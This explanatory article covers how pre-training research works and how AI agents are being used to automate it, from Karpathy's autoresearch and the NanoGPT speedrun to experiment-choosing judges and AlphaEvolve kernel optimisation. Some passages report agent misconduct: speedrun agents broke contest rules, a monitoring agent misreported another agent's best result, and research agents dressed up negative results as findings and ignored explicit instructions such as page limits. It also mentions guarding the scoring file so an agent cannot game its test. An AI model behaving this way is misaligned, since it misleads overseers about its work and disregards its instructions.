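# Using AI to speed up pre-training research, and its role in competition between AI laboratories

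## How pre-training research works

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage in building a large language model. A developer collects a very large body of text and code, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly adjusts a neural network's parameters so that it gets better at predicting each token from the ones before it. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information about language, facts and code, but needs further training to answer questions and follow instructions reliably. Pre-training researchers look for ways to get a better base model from the same amount of computing, or an equally good one from less. The companies that build the most capable models now use them in this research to write training code, run experiments and suggest changes to the design of the next base model.

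### Loss and perplexity

For each position in a text, a language model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The average loss over held-out data, which is text the developer kept out of training, is called the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to that number. If a model gives each of ten candidate tokens a probability of one in ten, its loss is −ln(0.1), or about 2.30, and its perplexity is 10, which is in effect the number of equally likely options left. A uniform guess over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.37, which *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists as the starting value for one well-known set of training runs.

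Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the company has for years used perplexity on held-out data as its primary measure of pre-training, and he published the figures for its models since GPT-3.5. He conceded several limits. Loss does not correspond to any task people care about, and it misses gains from later training, such as step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, because text is partly unpredictable and its true entropy is unknown. Developers also test on different data, and according to Mint's *Explained*, perplexities are comparable only when the models are tested on the same data and split it into tokens the same way. Some laboratories therefore report bits per byte, which measures the loss relative to the length of the raw text.

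Even within one laboratory, the model with the lowest loss may not be the best. In the training runs in *ArchSpace* (2026), the recipe with the lowest loss did not have the highest benchmark score, though all the losses were within 1% of each other.

### Scaling laws

A laboratory can rarely afford to train a very large model twice, so it has to learn from small ones. It can do this because loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as training grows. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described the pattern in *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020): loss follows a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this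 formula to their final losses:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of data. The training compute C, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is roughly 6ND, because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to calculate the correction. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times larger trained with the same compute budget.

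The published constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure and refitted the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged an error term instead of summing it, which made their fitting program stop too early, and rounding in the published text added to the error.

| Fit | E | A | B | α | β | Best tokens per parameter |
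|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues (unrounded) | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | about 20 |

The new fit agrees with the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues actually used for Chinchilla, 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users train a smaller model for much longer, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

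For a model of Chinchilla's size, the newer fit gives a loss of about 1.974, of which 1.817 is the floor. Researchers can hope to reduce only the remaining 0.157. Doubling the compute, split evenly between parameters and data, lowers the loss to about 1.956, a fall of less than 1%. A difference in loss this small can therefore be worth a great deal of money.

### The compute multiplier

Raw differences in loss are hard to interpret, so researchers convert them into compute. The compute multiplier of a new method is the compute that the old method would need to reach a given loss, divided by the compute that the new method needs. If a change reaches the same loss with 20% less compute, its multiplier is 1/0.8, or 1.25. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report from Microsoft's model-building division, Microsoft AI, calls this quantity "efficiency gain". To measure it, the team fits a curve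 of loss against compute for its existing recipe, trains a model with the proposed change, and uses the curve to find how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss.

Small gains compound. Ten independent improvements of 5% each multiply to 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, so a laboratory that collects many modest ideas can pull well ahead of one that waits for a breakthrough. But some improvements fix the same weakness, so they help less in combination than their separate results suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured a set of historical improvements one at a time. Together they should have given a multiplier of 21.7 over an older kind of network, but combined in one model they gave 7.9.

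A multiplier also depends on whether efficiency is measured in FLOPs or running time. Microsoft AI tested placing a mixture-of-experts layer, which passes each token through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, at every level of the model instead of every second one. One version had an average efficiency gain of 1.03 over the existing layout when measured in FLOPs, but 0.82, a clear loss, when measured in running time, because the operations ran less efficiently on the hardware. The team kept the alternating layout.

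### From an idea to the final run

Researchers can improve five things: the network's architecture, the optimizer (the rule that uses errors to adjust the parameters), the mix of training data, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment), and the training software, which determines how efficiently the hardware is used. For example, an optimizer called Muon was proposed in 2024 and has since been used to train some of the largest models.

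Muon began as a hypothesis about a weakness in AdamW, the usual optimizer. AdamW scales the update of each parameter separately, but most parameters in a language model belong to matrices, and a rule that treats each matrix as a whole might take better steps. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), Muon orthogonalizes the accumulated update of each matrix in the hidden layers, which evens out the update's strength across directions, while AdamW updates the remaining parameters. At this stage, people do nearly all the work. They read, look at earlier results, derive the rule and write the code. This takes little computation beyond checking that the code runs.

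The next step is the proxy experiment, a small training run that stands in for a large one. People choose the baseline, the model size and the range of settings, and the computers train dozens of models. The most common failure is an unfair comparison. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers, including several that were said to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. It found that many earlier studies had used a badly tuned AdamW. Raising only the learning rate to a good value made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast with AdamW, so almost any other optimizer would have looked good against the untuned version. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Stopping the runs early to save compute was also unreliable, because the ranking of two optimizers could flip in the last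 part of training, as the learning rate fell.

*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) shows the same problem with a later refinement of Muon, which weakens one of the optimizer's settings, weight decay, over the course of training. The change had a multiplier of 1.52 when both versions used the same settings, but this fell to 1.03 after Xin tuned both equally well. The study used a single graphics processor and models with at most 15 million active parameters (those that a mixture-of-experts model uses for any one token), so it is better evidence about method than about what would happen in a frontier model.

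An idea that survives goes on to a series of larger runs, often called a ladder. Microsoft AI's ladder has eight model sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters, all with the same proportions. Within each test, the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays constant. A change that keeps its advantage up the ladder becomes part of the baseline that the next idea has to beat. Reflection AI develops open-weight models, which anyone may download. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar ladder, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, for a target model of 23 billion. The company's researchers found little signal in models under half a billion. They also combine proposed changes and test the combination at the next size up, in case the separate gains do not add together.

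Researchers at this stage decide which ideas to test on the next rung, which takes much more compute. With a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. At 100 tokens per parameter, a run on Microsoft AI's 6.1-billion-parameter rung uses about 280 times as much compute as one on the lowest rung. The final run, with 34.7 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, used about 280 times as much as the 6.1-billion-parameter run. A well-chosen ladder still uses little compute compared with its target model. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), the small models had at most 1.3 billion parameters and together used about 1% of the compute of the two large models whose performance they were used to predict.

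Many ideas fail on the ladder. Microsoft AI notes that the apparent benefit of new designs and new data often shrinks as compute grows. One reason is that the best settings change with model size. When Xin extrapolated the best weight decay from two small models to a third, the estimate was 30 to 50% too high, and the resulting loss of quality was a sizeable fraction of the gain being tested. Another reason is that some faults, such as activations that grow without limit, appear only in large models or late in training. Ladder runs are also usually shorter, relative to model size, than the final run. Wen and colleagues found that Muon was the best optimizer at short training lengths, but two others overtook it at eight or more times the Chinchilla ratio.

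Researchers disagree about whether Muon's advantage holds at larger scales. Wen and colleagues found that the speedup over AdamW from such matrix-based optimizers fell from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. But *Muon* (2025), which studied the optimizer in models with a compressed form of attention, reported that it needed only 48 to 52% of AdamW's FLOPs at every size tested. That study matched the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's so that the two could share settings, a practice that Wen and colleagues distrust. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) may reconcile these findings. It reported that the gains persist if researchers adjust the learning rate and weight decay by the right rule as the model widens. It also warns that its learning-rate rule may fail at still larger sizes.

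Small training runs can also lead a laboratory to undervalue an idea. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, had an advantage over its predecessor that grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as their models improved.

The final run risks a large amount of compute on all the accepted changes at once. Reflection AI trained its model on 23.8 trillion tokens with 6,144 graphics processors in just under four weeks. During such a run, the computers work on a single job while people monitor the loss, deal with failed machines and restart from saved copies. They can compare the loss with a forecast, but the forecast is inexact. The scaling law in *ArchSpace* missed the losses of longer runs by about 1% on average, and at Chinchilla's scale a 1% difference in loss is equivalent to about a doubling of compute. Muon had to be modified before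 it was ready for runs of this kind. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that researchers added weight decay and adjusted the size of the updates, then trained Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Kimi K2, a large Chinese open-weight model, used a further variant, and Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters, also uses Muon.

### Three uses of AI in training

AI can contribute to this process in several ways, and public statements often don't distinguish between them. An AI system does pre-training research when it takes over steps of the work above: proposing the optimizer, coding it, running the proxy experiments or judging the results. Anthropic has a team to do this kind of research with its model Claude.

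Using a model to write or filter training data is a separate practice. The model's output changes the next model's training data, but people may still do all the research. Microsoft AI treats writing and filtering differently. It used no model-written text in pre-training and tried to remove AI-generated pages from its sources, but an outside summary of its report, also titled *MAI-Thinking-1*, lists prompted language models among the tools that sorted the data.

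Developers also use AI in research on the stages after pre-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. These stages can be very large. Reflection AI's main reinforcement-learning run used 10,500 processors for four weeks, more than its pre-training did. Better methods for these stages can make a model far more capable at coding or mathematics without changing the base model or its loss.

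## Agents that propose and run training experiments

A research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and interprets the results. Proxy experiments suit these agents because each one produces a loss that a program can compare with the previous best. In 2026 several groups gave agents a small training setup and let them look for improvements for days at a time.

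### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later joined Anthropic, published one such setup in March 2026. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, split it into three files. The first prepares the training text and contains the code that scores each model. The agent has to leave this file alone, so that it cannot improve its score by changing the test. The second contains the network, the optimizer (a mix of Muon and AdamW) and the training loop, and the agent may rewrite any part of it. The third contains instructions in ordinary English, and the person in charge edits only this file. The agent then repeats four steps:

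1. It makes a change to the training file.
2. It trains a model for five minutes on a single graphics processor, not counting start-up time.
3. It measures the model's bits per byte on held-out text.
4. If the figure is lower than before, it keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the change.

Each experiment trains for five minutes, so the agent can run about 12 an hour, or 100 overnight. The equal time limit lets it compare networks of different sizes and shapes. A change that slows down each training step must improve learning enough to make up for the smaller number of steps. Karpathy points out that the agent finds the best recipe for one machine and one time limit, so people with different hardware cannot compare their results. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, raised a more serious problem. A change might speed up learning in the first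 five minutes but leave the model stuck at a higher loss later on.

Karpathy left a private version of the system running for two days. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training time. The agent had worked on a model with 12 layers. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model with 24 layers, which trained 11% faster. Karpathy's *Leaderboard* (2026), a log of record training runs, lists how long eight H100 processors take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests called CORE. The agent's changes cut this time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, partly because the model now needed 8.7 training tokens per parameter instead of 9.5. Measured in running time, that is a compute multiplier of 1.12.

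These models are tiny. The leaderboard belongs to Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), whose 12-layer model is about the size of GPT-1. The default model in the public version of autoresearch is even smaller, with 50.3 million parameters according to the blog Vibe Code HQ. Karpathy estimates that training a model to GPT-2's level takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Chinchilla, already an old model, took about 15,000 times as much.

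Most of the 20 changes adjusted existing parts. The newsletter Latent Space lists normalization, regularization, attention, AdamW's settings and the initial parameter values. Critics on Hacker News argued that Bayesian optimization, an older method that fits a statistical model to past results to pick the next settings, would have found most of the changes faster. Karpathy replied that the agent learns from each experiment and can change the code in any way, but he conceded that it tends towards tuning without more specific instructions.

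For a second round he told the agent to look for ideas in the code of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. Training time fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours, and some of the gain came from new network code, including a "smear gate" and a "backout" connection. But people had already invented both, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists them among human improvements from 2025. The agent found the ideas, adapted them to different code and tested them. Researchers spend much of their time on this kind of work, so automating it is valuable, but this result is weaker evidence that agents can invent methods.

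A change of dataset suggested by a human had a larger effect than either round. Karpathy had tried several other sources of training text without success before a contributor suggested ClimbMix, which cut training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, or 27%. The agent could not have made this change in the public version of autoresearch, because the data is outside the file it may edit.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

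Contestants in the speedrun, which Keller Jordan started, try to train a 124-million-parameter model to a set loss as efficiently as possible. They publish their code, so anyone can follow human progress record by record. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, proposes to compare agents' contributions with this human progress.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce improvements that people had made in the speedrun. For each of 19 records, an agent received the code of the previous record. The researchers tested four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with six levels of hints. The 6,840 runs lasted about ten hours on average, and a language model read the agents' code to judge how much of the human change they had recreated.

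A year later, the company Prime Intellect asked two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, to beat the current human record (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). They competed in a version of the contest that fixes the architecture and data, so entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings. The winner is whoever reaches the target loss in the fewest training steps. In two weeks the agents did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours of H200 time. Claude's best recipe needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

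That is a 2% improvement, measured only in steps. The rules do not limit how long a step may take, so the improvement does not translate directly into a compute multiplier.

The agents depended heavily on human ideas. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every proposal to pass a novelty check. The agents produced a broad range of ideas, but none improved on the baseline. Meanwhile, the human contestants overtook the agents, which regained the lead only by using newly published human methods. A restart by the staff led Claude to one of these methods, a Muon variant called Contra-Muon. Neither agent reliably looked for new human entries once a run had begun.

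The agents were good at combining methods and sweeping settings, but they made mistakes that human researchers also make. They did not always retune the learning rate before judging a new optimizer, so they may have dropped good ideas too early. Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling, a shortcut that Wen and colleagues had found unreliable. Both agents kept adding components and rarely tested whether they could remove one. When Claude removed unhelpful components and retuned the rest in the final phase, its record improved by about 20 steps, a third of its eventual lead over the human entry.

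People also had to supervise the agents. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check what an agent was doing, but also because it had broken the rules or kept trying one method. During its first run, Claude spent about 22 hours waiting for directions, despite instructions to carry on alone. Codex rarely stopped, but it could spend hours on the same few settings. The staff also couldn't rely on the agents' summaries. A monitoring agent that ran on Claude reported Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex already had a run at 2,949.

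### Improvements that appear by chance

An agent that tries hundreds of changes and keeps the best will find apparent improvements even if none of the changes has any effect. Training involves random choices, such as the initial parameters, so the same recipe gives a slightly different result each time. Karpathy ran one record-setting recipe seven times and got CORE scores from 0.251 to 0.268, with three runs falling short of the 0.2565 target.

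Suppose that an agent tests 700 changes once each, that none has any effect and that the noise follows a normal distribution. The chance that any particular run scores more than 3.1 standard deviations above average is about 0.00097. The chance that all 700 stay below that level is (1 − 0.00097)⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.51, so the chance that at least one useless change exceeds it is about 0.49. The best of the 700 scores will, on average, also be about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. A researcher who had tested only one change could take such a result as strong evidence that the change helped, but after 700 tests noise alone would be expected to produce it.

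A rule that keeps every new best score has the same problem. If the changes do nothing, the first has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the baseline, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. Over 700 changes these chances add up to about 6, so the agent would keep about six worthless changes and its log would show steady progress. Karpathy's agent found 20, which is more than this simple model predicts from luck, but one can't tell from the total which of the 20 are real.

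Chance also exaggerates real gains. If changes have no effect on average, and their true effects vary as much as the noise does, then on average only half of a measured gain is real. If the agent runs each change five times and averages the results, the real share rises to five-sixths.

Testing everything five times takes a lot of compute, so the usual approach is to rerun only the promising candidates with new random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices) and ignore the scores that got them selected. If 20 useless changes survive the first round and each gets five new runs, the best of the 20 averages will be only about 0.8 single-run standard deviations above zero, instead of 3.1. The speedrun enforces a version of this by requiring each entry to clear a statistical threshold, and Claude's recipe at 2,950 steps was supported by 31 runs. Agents can learn to handle noise themselves.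 In a later study by Prime Intellect, staff gave agents a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise independently, and these runs were concentrated among the best results. In 42 runs the agent also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed changes the loss a little, because graphics processors are not perfectly consistent. This variation is much smaller than the difference between seeds, so two recipes are easier to compare when they use the same seed.

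A test on a larger model gives further protection. Karpathy trained the 24-layer model five times with the agent's changes and got an average CORE score of 0.2690, up from 0.2571 for the previous recipe, even though the new runs used less data. If the noise was as large as in the seven earlier runs, the difference is nearly four standard errors. It came from one planned comparison rather than the best of 700, and autoresearch does not optimize CORE. This is good evidence that the changes work as a group. To find out whether each one helps, someone has to remove them one at a time and retrain, as Prime Intellect's agents did.

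Repeating an experiment on a small model cannot show whether the change also works in larger ones. Karpathy had tuned his batch size, the amount of text processed before each update, on a 12-layer model. When he doubled it for a 26-layer model, training time fell from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. The old batch size was optimal for the smaller model but too small for the larger one. Moving from 12 to 24 layers can catch some errors of this kind, but it is a very short ladder of model sizes compared with Microsoft AI's.

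### Choosing which experiments to run

When an experiment takes five minutes, an agent can try almost any idea. At larger scales, a single test can take days, and an agent can write proposals much faster than a laboratory can run them. Human researchers choose what to run by guessing which ideas are likely to work, and two research groups have tested how well language models can do the same.

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) tests a change to an agent from Meta that builds a tree of solutions to a machine-learning problem. At each step, the ordinary agent writes one modification of its best solution so far and runs it. In the changed version, the agent writes 15 modifications, a language model compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. Foster and colleagues chose comparisons because language models had proved unreliable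 at predicting actual scores.

The paper tests two kinds of judge. An "inference-only" judge reads the plans, the code and the scores of earlier solutions. An "agentic" judge can also run five minutes of pilot experiments, usually with less data or fewer passes through it. The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the proposals and judged them, so no gain could be due to the judge being a more capable model than the proposer.

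The test was AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning tasks taken from research papers. Agents had 24 hours on one H200 processor for each task, and each run was repeated with ten seeds. A score of 0 corresponds to the worst agent on record and 1 to the best published result. The baseline, which picked a candidate at random, scored 0.684. The inference-only judge scored 0.711 and the agentic judge 0.729. For comparison, an agent that could run all 15 candidates and keep the one with the best validation score, counting only the winner's running time, scored 0.748. The agentic judge's pilot experiments therefore achieved about 70% of the possible gain from choosing well at each step.

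The baseline took the full 24 hours to reach 0.684, while the inference-only judge took 14.9 hours and the agentic judge took 15.5. On these tasks, better choices saved more than a third of the experiment compute.

The evidence for an improvement is fairly weak, however. A run with either judge had about a 59% chance of beating a baseline run on a randomly chosen task, but the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals were 50.7% and 50.2%, barely above the 50% expected if the judges made no difference. The main inference-only result also does not count the judge's thinking time, though counting it lowers the score only to 0.708. Foster and colleagues tested just one agent design, one model and one benchmark.

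Their results also have little direct bearing on pre-training. AIRS-Bench includes tasks from fields such as bioinformatics and time-series forecasting, and the agents set their two new records using existing language models rather than training new base models. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the agent fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, it wrote better prompts and took a majority vote over ten answers.

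In a separate test on 1,000 pairs of past solutions, leading language models picked the better solution in 65 to 67% of cases by reading alone. The figure rose to 79% with five minutes of pilot runs and 84% with four hours. However, pilot runs that dropped the learning-rate schedule to save time led to much worse choices.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 could predict the results of pre-training experiments on models with 100 to 190 million parameters. They use "research world model" to mean a model that predicts an experiment's result before anyone runs it. They gave Claude a description of a training recipe and a proposed change, and asked how much the change would improve the score. In some tests they also supplied records of earlier experiments with their measured results. They drew on 2,653 records, which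 had taken 171,862 H100-hours to produce.

One baseline was the same model without any records. Another was nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts that a change will do about as well as the most similar changes in the records. The table shows how well each method ranked unseen changes when the records came from the same training setup. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order was exactly right, and 0 means it was no better than guessing.

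| Experiments | Stage | Claude without records | Nearest neighbours | Claude with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3, 100M parameters | Pre-training | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion model, 170M parameters | Pre-training | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Distillation for mathematics | Post-training | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for code | Post-training | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Faster running of a finished model | Inference | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

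Records from other setups also helped, but less. Across five pre-training setups, the average correlation rose from 0.63 without records to 0.73 with records from the other four. Nearest-neighbour regression reached only 0.36, because the same change can have opposite effects in different recipes. For example, it predicted that one variant of Muon would improve nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte, because most Muon variants had lowered the loss in other setups. But nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made the model 0.036 bits per byte worse. Even without records, Claude had predicted that the model would be 0.035 worse.

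Better rankings mostly led to better choices. When Claude chose three of 16 changes, records from the other pre-training setups halved the average gain it lost by missing the best candidate, although they didn't help in one of the five setups. Wang and colleagues also ran a complete research loop on the 100-million-parameter model, limited to 24 selected experiments. The best improvement found was 15.8% larger when the loop started with records from the same setup, and 11.6% larger when it started with records from elsewhere.

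The records mattered more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models on the OLMo3 experiments, and the weakest model with records ranked changes better than the strongest without them. Giving Claude much more time to reason raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas adding records at the lowest reasoning setting raised it to 0.89. A laboratory that has logged thousands of its own training runs could therefore have a competitive advantage that a rival cannot get by using the same language model.

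The predictions are still too coarse to replace experiments. Given records from other setups, Claude's average error was 0.012 bits per byte. The first three records on the nanochat leaderboard were within 0.004 of each other, so an error of that size would hide the difference between them. Wang and colleagues transferred knowledge between small models with different recipes, but they did not test whether records from small models can predict the effect of a change in a model a thousand times larger, which is what a laboratory most needs to know before a final run.

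### Research without an automatic score

Agents can work on post-training, the later stages of training, in much the same way, as long as there is a benchmark to aim at. In Yu, Yin and colleagues' *AutoTrainess* (2026), agents had ten hours on one processor to train small base models to do well on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. Models trained by an agent using GPT-5.4 scored 23.2 on average when the agent had only a command line, and 26.9 when the researchers added tools and written procedures that captured how experienced engineers prepare data, train and evaluate. The developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the models scored 51.1, though the developers had not worked under the same time limit.

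Much research has no target that a program can score. Someone has to decide what question to ask, what evidence would answer it and when to abandon an approach. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving algorithms, avoids these decisions because a program scores every candidate. Some groups have tested AI on open-ended research by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, but reviewers are inconsistent. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

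In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so it could not look up the answers. The people who wrote the papers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's work. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, so neither was a search for a lower pre-training loss. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for GPUs and full web access.

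It did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors firmly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the choice of data and experiments was unprincipled and the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

According to the logs, the agents proposed directions much like those of the original authors, but tested them on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, and presented the negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They asked other AI systems for reviews dozens of times, and none recommended acceptance. Many of these reviews raised the same problems that human reviewers raised later, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of designing better experiments. Both agents stopped with hours left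 and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the page limit.

The sample was very small, at two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues checked one possible explanation by repeating one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and found nearly all the same failures. They plan to test more papers with newer models, including Opus 5.

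## Faster training software, kernels and chips

Making existing code run faster is the easiest part of pre-training research to automate. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed mainly at deciding what evidence would answer a question, and work on speed rarely requires that decision. The new code must produce the same output as the old code, so a program can compare the two on test inputs and then time them, often within minutes. Testing a new optimizer takes longer because the agent has to train models of several sizes to find out whether the loss falls. A faster version of the same calculation should leave the loss unchanged, and the laboratory can time it at the model size it plans to use.

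Much of this work concerns kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor or another AI chip. A training run executes the same kernels repeatedly. In many slow kernels, the chip spends its time waiting for data, because it can calculate faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory.

One example is attention, the step in which a transformer scores the tokens of a text against one another. A simple kernel writes the whole table of scores to memory, about 67 million entries for a text of 8,192 tokens, and reads it back. *AVO* (2026) explains that FlashAttention works through the table in blocks and keeps only running totals, so it never stores the full table. The results differ only by rounding, for which testers allow a small tolerance.

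### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The system picks a parent program from an archive, along with other earlier programs to serve as inspiration.
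2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model replies with edits, each of which gives a passage of code and its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits to the parent and runs the evaluation function on the result.
5. It adds promising programs to the archive with their scores, and the loop starts again.

AlphaEvolve keeps an archive of many programs, whereas Karpathy's autoresearch builds only on its current best version. AlphaEvolve can therefore return to an approach that was not the best when it first appeared. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly writes many candidate edits, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplies a better one. The user can save computing by ordering the tests from easiest to hardest, so that weak candidates fail early.

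Novikov and colleagues say that thousands of model outputs are enough for a search, and that spending about 100 compute-hours on each candidate is feasible. Testing 1,000 candidates would then take 100,000 compute-hours. If each test takes one minute on one chip, testing 1,000 candidates takes about 17 hours on that chip, which is why this kind of search suits kernels well. The method cannot be used where a person has to carry out the experiment or judge the result.

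Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reported results from the company's own systems. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which made an important kernel in Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The comparison was with expert-designed rules, according to *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*. AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster, though the announcement doesn't give the effect on a whole model. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity and had been in use for over a year.

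Google has published little since then about the effect on its own training runs. Google Cloud repeated the 23% and 1% figures in December 2025. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May 2026, gives no new figure for Gemini but reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. Experts had probably worked less on Klarna's code than on Gemini's, which would have left more room for improvement.

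### The arithmetic of partial speed-ups

A kernel can become much faster without much effect on the whole training run, because everything else still takes as long as before. If a kernel takes up a share p of the running time and becomes k times as fast, the whole run becomes faster by this factor:

1/((1−p) + p/k)

The term 1−p is the time that stays the same, and p/k is the time the improved kernel now needs. This relationship is Amdahl's law.

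Google's two figures give a rough estimate of p. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%, of its own running time. If this saves 1% of the run's total time, the kernel originally took about 0.01/0.187, or 5%, of that total. The 1% could be rounded from anything between 0.5 and 1.5%, so the kernel's share could be between 3 and 8%. If the share was 5%, reducing the kernel's running time to zero would make the whole run only about 1.05 times as fast.

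| Share of running time | Part runs 1.23 times as fast | Part runs 2 times as fast | Part runs 10 times as fast | Part takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.20 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

A 1% saving is still worth having. Reflection AI's pre-training run took about 4 million processor-hours, so 1% would be about 40,000 processor-hours, nearly three times what Prime Intellect's agents used on the NanoGPT speedrun.

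Later papers report larger gains on individual kernels. *KernelEvolve* (2025), from Meta, reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads and a cut in development time from weeks to hours. *MaxKernel* (2026) describes a system that writes kernels for TPUs, Google's AI chips. *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026) gives the system's average speed-up as 2.32 times on eight production kernels and 1.58 times on 50 test tasks. If one of those production kernels took up 5% of a training run's time, speeding it up 2.32 times would make the whole run about 3% faster.

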